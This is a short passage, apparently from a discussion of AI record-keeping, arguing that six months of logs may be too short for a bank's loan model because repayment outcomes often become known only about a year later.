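Six months of logs may also be too short for the loan model. Unless banking law requires it to keep records longer, the bank could delete the record of a decision before it learns, perhaps a year later, whether the borrower has repaid.
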